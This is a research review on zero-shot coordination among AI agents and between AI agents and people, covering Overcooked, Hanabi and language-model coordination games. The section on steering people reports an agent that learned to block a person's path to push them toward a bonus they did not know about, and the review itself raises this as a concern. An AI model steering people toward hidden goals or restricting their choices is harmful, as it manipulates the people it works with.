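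Researchers knew only small sets of policies that met the requirement until Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed one that contains every policy a computer can run, along with the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that same set. Leike and colleagues also showed that in an unknown environment, an agent that always takes the best action according to its beliefs may never learn to act well. Agents that use Thompson sampling (drawing one hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting on it for a while) do approach an equilibrium.

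This result shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't explain how to build a working agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a later construction that is limit-computable, which means a program can approach the right answer through a series of guesses that eventually settles, but may never be able to determine that it has settled.

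Even true beliefs may not earn Alice much. Suppose she gives φ₁ a probability of 0.6 and φ₂ a probability of 0.4. She starts with row 1 because its expected long-run payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 per round, compared with 1.4 for row 2. If Bob is following φ₂, she learns this from his first move and can predict him perfectly from then on. But she has already set off the trigger, so she will never earn more than 1 per round.

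*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a harsher limit. In some games where players are uncertain about each other's rewards, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the action reveals information, the other player responds to it, and the prediction becomes out of date. The theorem relies on uncertainty about rewards, so it does not directly apply to partners who know that they share all their rewards. Such partners can still get caught in the same loop if they are unsure what the other will do.

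### Leading a partner who answers your last move

An adaptive partner can also be an advantage, because an agent can lead it to a better joint outcome. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) works out how to do this when the partner always plays the best response to the agent's last move. In its example, a new trading program works with an old one that a firm depends on and cannot easily modify. The new program knows the rule the old one follows.

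| | Partner picks 0 | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent picks 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent picks 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Suppose both have been picking 0 and earning 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, so two rational learners who each expect the other to continue could stay there forever, even though the payoff in the bottom right cell is 40.

The agent can switch directly to 2. Its partner is still responding to the earlier 0, so they earn nothing in that round, but the partner then picks 2 as well and they earn 40 in each round after that. The agent can also pick 1 first. Its partner still picks 0 in that round, and they earn 10. The agent then picks 2 while its partner responds to the earlier 1 by picking 1, and they earn 33. After that, both pick 2.

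| Plan | Next round | Second round | Third round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Jump to 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Go through the middle row | 10 | 33 | 40 | 83 |

The middle route takes a round longer to reach 40 but earns 3 more in total. Leading lowers the agent's payoff at first in return for a higher payoff later, so with only two rounds left the agent should stay at 0, which earns 50, compared with 43 for the middle route and 40 for the jump.

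A partner with a longer memory is harder to lead. Suppose it responds to the mix of the agent's last three moves. The agent must then pick 2 twice before its partner follows, so the direct route earns 0 twice before reaching 40. The middle route earns 10, 10, 33, 33 and 33 before reaching 40. Compared with earning 40 throughout, the direct route is now slightly better, losing 80 rather than 81. Stone and colleagues reach the same conclusion but report a larger gap, because they count the opening round, which earns 25, as a loss of 25 on the middle route but 15 on the direct one.

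Games in which the direct jump is not always best are more common among larger tables. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random tables of each size and looked for starting points from which the agent should take at least one intermediate step. When the partner remembered only one move, they found such a starting point in 44 of the 3 × 3 tables and 928 of the 10 × 10 tables. Finding the best route is easy with a one-move memory, but it is NP-hard when the memory can be longer, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In 30 seconds on a laptop, their program could solve a 60 × 60 table with a one-move memory but only a 4 × 4 table with a five-move memory.

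The best destination can change if the partner sometimes acts at random. In another of their tables, depending on the partner's action, one row pays 70, 70, 98 or 100, and another pays 70, 98, 99 or 80. The agent should lead a reliable partner to the 100. But if the partner picks at random 40% of the time, heading for the 100 earns an average of 93.8 per round, while heading for the 99 earns 94.1. The 99 is better in that case because the partner's random moves do less harm in its row.

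All these calculations assume that the agent knows its partner's rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (2014) drops this assumption and considers how many layers deep an agent should model a partner who may also be modelling it. It concludes that only a limited number of layers is useful in two-player teams.

### Finding out whether a partner will follow

An agent that doesn't know its partner's rule has to find out whether the partner will follow its lead. Agents trained with a population of fixed partners rarely learn to do this. Each training partner keeps to its own convention, so the agent learns to adopt that convention quickly, even when it is poor and a new partner might have switched to a better one.

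Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, tried to correct this by training an agent with partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. Their method has three steps:

1. Train agents by self-play and use their cross-play scores to sort them into conventions.
2. Train adaptive partners, each with agents from several conventions but never from all of them.
3. Train the final agent with the fixed agents from step 1 and the adaptive partners from step 2.

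The final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has. It learns to try a better convention for a few rounds, then switch to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

Such a test is worthwhile if the partner is likely enough to follow. Suppose the partner uses a convention that yields 4 points per round, another would yield 10, and 20 rounds remain. If the agent gives in at once, it scores 80. If it spends five rounds scoring nothing while it tries the better convention, it ends up with 150 if the partner follows, and 60 if the partner doesn't and the agent then gives in. The test is worth making if the chance that the partner will follow is above 2 in 9, about 22%.

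Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three games. In the matching game, players try to pick the same action for 20 rounds. In the meeting game, they must go to the same landmark out of six. In Task-Relay, they use tools to build one of five objects, and they do best when they divide the work. The table gives normalized scores for the versions of these games in which every convention has a different value. "Best other" is the highest score among seven versions of earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi.

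| Game | Fixed partners: best other | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best other | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

In the matching game, the agent spent three to six rounds testing a partner that was committed to the worst convention, while most other agents gave in within three. Sriraman and colleagues estimate that such testing loses 0–5% with fixed partners and gains 10–50% with adaptive ones. The loss was sometimes larger, as in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value. There, the agent scored 74.3 with fixed partners, and the best other method scored 81.3.

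The gain in Task-Relay is large because an agent that is willing to lead can break a deadlock that only adaptive players face. When two players are both ready to follow, each may keep taking harmless actions while waiting for the other to commit, and nothing gets built.

Sriraman and colleagues used only simulated partners in games with a handful of known conventions. This restriction is how the method avoids the impossibility theorem, which Loftin co-wrote. The method does well with the kinds of adaptation its designers expected, but it has no guarantee for other kinds.

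### When to drop a plan

A partner may change course while the agent is mid-task. Suppose the agent sets off to wash a plate because its partner is chopping, and the partner then goes to wash plates too. The agent may recognize the change and still finish the job it started. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) calls this the belief-action gap and measures it as the share of decision points at which an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but chooses or continues a task that doesn't fit.

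Their agent uses a language model to choose tasks and a separate program to carry them out. It also keeps a belief about the partner's current task and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each update, it checks how likely the partner's latest actions were under its current best guess. If it checked afterward, the belief might already have moved to a task that explains those actions, and the agent would miss that they contradicted its earlier guess.

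A partner's unlikely action may be only a detour, so the agent drops its task and asks the language model for a new one only if its guess about the partner was confident and had been stable for a while, and it hasn't just replanned.

Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, a similar language-model planner that does not revise its beliefs during play. Both agents played with 12 simulated partners that preferred different tasks, such as plating or washing. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's task almost equally often, 79% and 78% of the time, but the belief-action gap was 0.20 for the new agent and 0.41 for ProAgent. The gaps were 0.28 and 0.38 in a ring-shaped kitchen, and 0.42 and 0.47 in Forced Coordination.

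The researchers also tested other rules for deciding when to replan. The table gives results for the open kitchen with partners that prefer plating or washing.

| The agent replans | Average reward | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts a stable, confident guess | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten timesteps | 1,490 | 43 |
| When the partner finishes a task or picks up a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
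| When a second language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |

The rewards are practically the same, given that scores varied by about 400 from game to game, but an agent that waits for a contradiction calls the language model far less often. Replanning at the right time seemed to matter more than telling the model about the partner. The average reward in this setting was 1,405 with interruptions but no mention of the belief in the model's instructions, and 1,190 with the belief in the instructions but no interruptions.

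Replanning at the right time does not make up for a weak planner. In most settings, agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher, and in Forced Coordination the new agent scored almost nothing. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, although the newer GPT-5.2 did about equally well. The partners changed tasks according to their own preferences and the state of the kitchen, so the study shows more about adapting to a changing partner than about influencing one.

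### Steering people

People don't follow a known rule, and letting an agent experiment on them can be slow or unsafe. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other. Offline reinforcement learning uses these recordings to estimate the value of each action, without any new play. The version they used also lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't cover, so the agent is less likely to choose moves with unknown results.

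The researchers changed the rewards so that a good result depended on the person doing something they had no particular reason to do. A soup was worth double in Asymmetric Advantages if the person delivered it, and in Forced Coordination if it contained only tomatoes. Nobody told the people about these bonuses, according to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*.

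The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the person and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used a plate this way. The agent combined the behavior of people who had put down plates they picked up by mistake with that of others who had picked up plates that happened to be close by.

In tests with ten people, pairs with this agent averaged 220 points when the person's deliveries counted double, about 50% more than with the next best method. In the tomato task they averaged 165 points, about double the scores with other agents, which included agents that imitated human play and a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

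In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues tried to change people's habits for longer than one move. Tomato soup again earned double the reward, and the agent estimated its partner's current strategy from the last few steps. It learned to stand between the person and the onions, then return to its own work once the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. It scored higher than an agent that saw the same history but had no separate training in summarizing the partner's strategy.

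To check whether the agent scored higher with people only because it cooked better, the researchers paired all the agents with a scripted partner that picked up onions whatever the agent did. The agents then scored about the same, which suggests that the advantage with people came from changing what people did. Rewards also rose between the first and last 100 timesteps of each game, but this is weaker evidence, since the pots start empty and people may improve with practice.

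Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, built steering into training with simulated partners, without using any human recordings. They first trained a varied pool of teams and gave each agent extra reward for actions that made a useful follow-up by a partner more likely. A neural network then learned to recognize which team in the pool the current play resembled. If p(m) is the estimated probability that the play matches team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the play is

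Q = Σₘ p(m) S(m)

The final agent earned a bonus during training whenever Q rose over the next few steps. For example, if play at first resembles a team that scores 0.4 as much as one that scores 0.9, Q is 0.65. If the probability assigned to the better team then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, Q rises to 0.8, and the bonus is proportional to the increase of 0.15.

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with it, and the other 20 played in pairs with it as a third cook. Each person or pair also played with two agents trained for partner diversity, GAMMA and a maximum-entropy agent, in three kitchens. The steering agent scored significantly higher than both in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With one person in a kitchen called Pipeline, where players must complete several steps before earning any reward, it averaged 251, compared with 217 and 174.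 With two people in Forced Coordination, it averaged 479, compared with 435 and 423. The study had no partner that couldn't be influenced, so it does not show how much of the gain came from steering people and how much from better cooking. People trusted the machine partners less than they trusted each other.

Steering helps a person only if the agent is right about what the person wants. In the tomato experiment, the person believed that all soups were equally valuable, while the agent pursued a bonus the person didn't know about. The two shared the reward, so the steering did no harm. But the agent would have obstructed a person who wanted onion soup in the same way, and its higher score would have looked like success. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword" for this reason, and want agents to account for their uncertainty about human values.

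Some methods of influence also leave people less choice than others. A person can ignore a plate on the counter, but can't walk through an agent that is blocking the onions. Micah Carroll, who led the original Overcooked study and was not involved in this one, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a game but could be dangerous if an AI kept people away from real places or information. He added that people don't yet have a good way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept, for example that it may argue for a plan but not force them to follow it.

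## Does a high team score show good teamwork?

An agent that blocks a person's way to the onions can raise the team's score without being a good partner. Most studies still compare agents by score, although the same score can mean different things with different partners.

| Test | What a high score is evidence for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The agent can do the task with a partner that has all its habits | Private codes that only a copy understands |
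| Cross-play within one method | Separate training runs lead to compatible habits | Habits that all these runs share and people don't |
| Cross-play between methods | The agent can work with several kinds of program | Ways in which people differ from all of them |
| Human proxy | The agent fits recorded human play | Learning, frustration and situations absent from the recordings |
| People | The pair did well in these games | Who did the work, and whether the person liked the partner |

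Agents can rank in one order when they play with copies of themselves and in the opposite order when they play with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for the two-player game. In a study by Hu and colleagues, people averaged 9.2 with a self-play agent that averages 24.0 with itself. Intentional AI, a rule-based program that chooses hints by what it wants its partner to do, averaged only 12.6 with itself but 15.0 with people. The studies used different players and decks, so small differences between their scores mean little, but the gap between 9.2 and 15.0 is large.

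### One cook can do all the work

Suppose a person can make five soups alone, worth 100 points, in Counter Circuit, where neither cook needs the other. If their partner is an agent that stands in a corner all game, the pair still scores 100. Another pair might also score 100 with one player passing onions over the counter and the other cooking them. Comparing each score with what the person earns alone would show that the idle agent added nothing.

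The division of work can also change while the score stays the same. In an Overcooked study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI gradually took over more of the deliveries and left more of the onions to their partner, with no visible change in the team's performance. Some researchers therefore measure more than the number of soups delivered. Kang and colleagues, for example, counted collisions per delivery when 40 people played with their agents.

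### Counting actions that depend on the partner

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured how much each cook relied on the other. They describe every action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, which it makes true. Putting an onion on an empty counter has the effect "onion on counter", which is a precondition for picking that onion up. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

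effects(earlier action) ⊆ preconditions(later action)

An interdependent pair of actions is constructive if it also meets these conditions:

- The object ends up as part of a delivered soup.
- The giver does not get the object back later in the same state.
- The receiver has not already held the object in that state.

Cooks who pass the same onion back and forth therefore gain nothing on this measure.

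The researchers tested four kinds of agent: Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training, HSP (whose training partners have biased preferences) and COLE (which concentrates on partners the agent cannot yet work with). All four were trained with populations of partners and rewarded for serving soup. The study recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot. The table gives average results with people, and the "per soup" columns divide the number of constructive pairs by the number of soups, each worth 20 points.

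| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive pairs | Per soup | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive pairs | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| Maximum-entropy | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

Reward and constructive pairs were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The strong correlation comes mostly from the kitchen's layout. Three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup, so each soup produces about four constructive pairs regardless of which agent is playing.

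In Counter Circuit, teams could earn the same reward through very different play. COLE and HSP both scored 120 in self-play, but COLE's games had 10.2 constructive pairs and HSP's had 1.8. Two copies of the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 60 with no constructive pairs.

The agents also ignored most offers of help. When people in Counter Circuit put down something the agent could have used, the agents left it unused between 70% and 98% of the time. In another Counter Circuit test, a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. HSP and Fictitious Co-Play used none of them and scored 0. COLE and the maximum-entropy agent scored 36 and 43 but left most of the onions unused.

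Biswas and colleagues trace this to training. Passing an onion helps only if the partner picks it up, and partners that are still learning rarely do. Suppose a pass saves six steps when the partner takes the onion and wastes four when it doesn't. Passing then saves steps on average only if the partner takes the onion more than 40% of the time. An agent whose training partners take it less often learns to carry onions itself, and may never discover that passing them can be faster.

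A low count doesn't always mean bad teamwork. Two cooks who use separate pots and stay out of each other's way may cooperate well without passing anything. When Biswas and colleagues added a training bonus for constructive pairs, the agents produced more of them, and so depended on each other more, but earned about the same reward for serving soup.

### Understanding more than the literal hint

In Hanabi, players depend on each other mainly through hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) tested whether a partner's choices convey more than the literal content of those hints in *The Convention Gap*. For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If a card was equally likely to be any of four cards and only one would fit, its probability of failure was 75%. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus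 the actual failure rate.

| Who played the cards | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Average scores give a less stable comparison because they depend on how lost games are scored. If losing all three lives reduces the score to 0, the pairs of programs averaged 10.7 and the mixed pairs 7.2. If players keep their points, the averages are 11.7 and 12.1, too close to show which pairs did better.

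People's results also depended on which of three programs they played with. They took similar risks with each, but their cards failed 14% of the time with Full, 18% with Intentional and 34% with Outer. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt particular actions from the person, while Outer does not. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

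When people played a card that no hint had pointed to, it failed 22% of the time with a human partner, compared with an expected 69%. With a program as partner, such cards failed 84% of the time, compared with an expected 72%. People may have read a message into the program's behaviour that wasn't there.

A larger gap does not necessarily mean better play. Full's gap was 16.9 points, but 15% of its cards failed. Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero because they almost never played a card unless they were certain it would fit.

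### Similar scores, different preferences

Siu and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2021 in which 29 people each played three Hanabi games with an Other-Play agent, which had trained with relabelled colours, and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The players did not know which program they were playing with, and the order varied. In self-play, the Other-Play agent averages 24.1 points and SmartBot averages 23.0.

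The two partners' scores with people did not differ significantly (p = .709), though a study of this size could miss a modest difference. But the players clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better Hanabi player. They were divided only on which partner demanded more mental effort.

Even players who scored far higher with Other-Play preferred SmartBot. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

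The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced players did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some players found the games with Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it.

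### What people want from an AI partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played with two of eight programs and rated their teamwork. The correlation between team score and rating was 0.35. It fell to 0.20 when the researchers excluded a program that moved at random, which means team score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Without that program, a program's average score with other kinds of program did not predict its ratings.

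Off-belief agents, which learn to start from the literal meaning of hints, received some of the highest ratings, so people can like a learned partner. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings this time, unlike in 2021. A different mix of players may explain the change, because the 2021 players were mostly experienced, and the less experienced among them had also rated the two programs alike.

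The program's obvious blunders annoyed players, who could press a button whenever their partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came just after the program played a card, 43% followed a card it should have known would fail.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked 94 students to rate how cooperative three kinds of Hanabi partner were on a scale from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, a rule-based program 3.7 and a learned program 2.4. The learned program had trained only with the rule-based one, so its low rating may reflect weak play with anyone else. The students also knew whether each partner was human or artificial when they rated it, which could have affected their answers.

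In Overcooked, preferences have followed scores more closely. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people played with a self-play agent and with another trained to handle varied behaviour. They scored higher with the second agent and preferred it in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where it had no clear advantage on either measure. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to track an unseen partner. When 66 people tried it, it averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for two other agents, and 73% of them made it their first choice.

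People also notice when a partner adapts. In *CooT* (2025), half of 36 people chose an agent that adjusts based on its earlier games with the same partner, and many commented that it improved over time. Players in the study by Liang and colleagues praised both adaptation and consistency. One was pleased that the agent began putting onions on the counter after the player had started doing so.

A person may also want something the score does not reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, which takes more steps in that kitchen. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained only to score well spoils the plan because it has learned to make only onion soup. This person might prefer a partner that helped with the tomatoes, even if it served fewer soups.

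### A Hanabi challenge with hidden human proxies

Testing with people is slow. In the 2021 Hanabi study, a session of six games took between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, so 1,000 games at that rate would take at least 250 hours. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster test in which every agent plays with the same human proxies.

The researchers built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website whose players share a published set of conventions. They first trained networks to imitate the players. These clones often lost all their lives in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers improved them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. The share of two-player games that scored zero fell from between 11% and 18% to 0.1% or less.

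The improved proxies remained fairly close to human play. In two-player games they had not trained on, their most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the original clones' did. They also gave hints roughly as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played.

Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games for training, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, but kept the proxies on their own server. Entrants register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, so they can't repeatedly adjust an agent to suit the proxies. In an optional second test, agents predict human moves in hidden games. The table shows selected results from the first two-player leaderboard.

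| Agent playing with the proxies | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

The best agent used no human games. An agent trained with a clone of the full dataset reached 22.59, so the method that scored 19.41 seems to have had too little data. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, which suggests it did well in most games and lost all its lives in many others. The clone of the released games predicted human moves better than the off-belief agent did, but it was by far the worst partner.

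DeepSeek-R1, a language model, scored highest in the three-player game, with 14.62 points when the researchers described the human conventions to it. It played only 100 games, and the off-belief agent did not take part because no trained three-player version was available. The proxies averaged 20.86 points when they played with each other.

### Can a proxy that does not learn represent people?

The proxies' networks do not change during the test, but they take the game's history as input, so an unexpected hint can affect how a proxy plays the remaining turns. Unlike a person, a proxy does not carry anything it has learned about its partner into the next game. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation in their Overcooked models, since real people learn and adapt as they play.

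Testing agents with a proxy that starts afresh each game can change which agent looks better. Suppose people average 15 points with agent A in every game. With agent B, they score 10 in the first game, then 14, 18, 20, 20 and 20 as they learn its habits. Over six games they average 17 with B, so B is the better partner. The proxy would keep scoring 10 with B, so A would rank first.

How much people learn about a partner in a few games is less clear. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, but the partner changed between the sets, so people were probably getting used to the game. The rise within each set, where the partner stayed the same, was not quite significant (p = .061). People can also lose patience with a partner, as some did with Other-Play, and nothing in the proxies' training would make the proxies do so.

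The recordings also limit the proxies. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that none of the released two-player games scored below 13 or ended with the loss of all three lives. These games averaged about 23.4 points, compared with 18.5 in a wider sample from the same website. The full training set also averaged about 23, so the proxies mostly represent successful games between people who know the same conventions. A beginner, or an expert facing a program for the first time, may play quite differently.

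The choice of proxy also affects the result. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 21.04 here but 16.76 with the human proxy in the original Off-Belief Learning study, although in both tests a team scored 0 if it lost all three lives. A fixed proxy is useful for comparing agents under identical conditions. Its scores are probably most informative about first games with experienced hanab.live players, but even that use needs checking. Dizdarević and colleagues propose having people play with the proxies and comparing those games with games between people.

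## Can language models coordinate with partners they do not know?

Self-play agents develop conventions during training, so agents from separate runs have no particular reason to develop the same ones. Language models learn from human text before they see any game, and different companies train on overlapping text. Two models that have never played together may therefore share conventions, much as many of Schelling's students independently chose Grand Central as a meeting place. But human text contains many conventions, and each model may settle on a different one. The published tests cover models released between 2023 and 2026, and findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

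### Saturday night, Florida and money

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists several options, and players either pick one freely, guess what a partner would pick, or try to match a partner who is also trying to match them. The researchers asked each question 90 times, shuffling the options.

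They scored the answers with a normalized coordination index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Players who choose at random score about 1, and players who all agree on a question with five options score 5. The table gives averages for people and for two families of large open models from 2024.

| City and instruction | People | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 | Qwen 2 and 2.5 |
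|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick freely | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, try to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick freely | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, try to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed far more than people did when nobody was trying to match. Trying to match helped people much more than it helped the models. In Nottingham, it raised people's score by 0.98, compared with 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits, which are partly specific to a model family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama and Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-oss models from 2025, the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

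Some of the questions show where the habits differ from people's.

| Options | People's usual answer with a partner in mind | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Mostly whichever came first in the list |
| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Mostly chocolate when trying to match |
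| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |

The models' stated reason for choosing the first option was often that another model would probably choose it too. This strategy fails when the partner sees the list in a different order. Aharon and colleagues ran the GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found no clear improvement with more reasoning. The larger model often still chose the first item of a shuffled list after reasoning for longer.

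Telling models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham helped more, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night. In another prompt, the researchers advised models to choose the option most unlike the others. Models then chose Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list, and their score on that question rose to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had mostly chosen Florida, so a model and a person would usually have failed to match.

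Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. When players were trying to match and the model received the plain prompt, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. With the prompt about the partner's city, the gaps shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

The Nottingham figure is worse than it looks. Suppose the mixed group was half people and half model answers. A quarter of random pairs are then two people, a quarter are two model answers, and half are one of each. If M is the model's score with itself and X its score with people,

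2.18 − 0.87 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼M + ½X

Since M can hardly be below 1, X is at most slightly above 1. A person and the model matched about as often as two players choosing at random, or less often.

### Copies that know they are copies

Coordinating should be easier for a model paired with itself, since its partner has the same tendencies. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other players were copies of the same model, then had them play single rounds without communicating. Each copy received the payoff table and gave a probability for each action.

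The score is 1 for the best joint outcome, −1 for the worst, and 0 for the symmetric Nash equilibrium with the lowest total reward. In the dinner game, players in that equilibrium each toss a coin and meet half the time. Copies that met 75% of the time would score 0.5.

Two recent commercial models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, where the players' interests partly conflict. The other 11 models were open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They mostly beat the equilibrium when the copies needed to make the same choice, but several failed when the copies needed to choose differently. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in those games because their copies kept making the same choice.

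Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the copies having nothing to tell them apart. The commercial models' success suggests that they did have something. If both copies choose the first of two actions with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies did much better than that, so they must have acted on some difference between them. One copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2, and a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would be enough to make them choose differently.

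Larger groups were harder. In games between two teams of two or three agents, with three actions each, most of the open models scored below the equilibrium. The researchers left the two commercial models out of these games because of the cost.

### A light that means "cat" to one model and "dog" to another

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, reused the cat-and-dog game from the Off-Belief Learning study. Alice can send a free light signal, which scores 10 if Bob reads it correctly and −10 if he doesn't, or remove the wall for a certain 5. The researchers explained in the prompt that separately developed agents would play together, and asked for a high score in those pairings.

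In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, then chose "on" for cat on the grounds that an action goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a warning and called "on" for dog the "natural convention". The two models, both from late 2025, had settled on opposite codes, and each treated its arbitrary choice as obvious.

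Other models sent no usable signal. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think nearly always removed the wall. Renaming the signals to "red light" and "blue light" also made the GPT models more likely to remove the wall, although the rewards had not changed.

The next table shows how often three newer models removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort.

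| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but hurt GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often imagined a shared convention when it reasoned longer. Newer models also did not always do better than older ones. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, far more often than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

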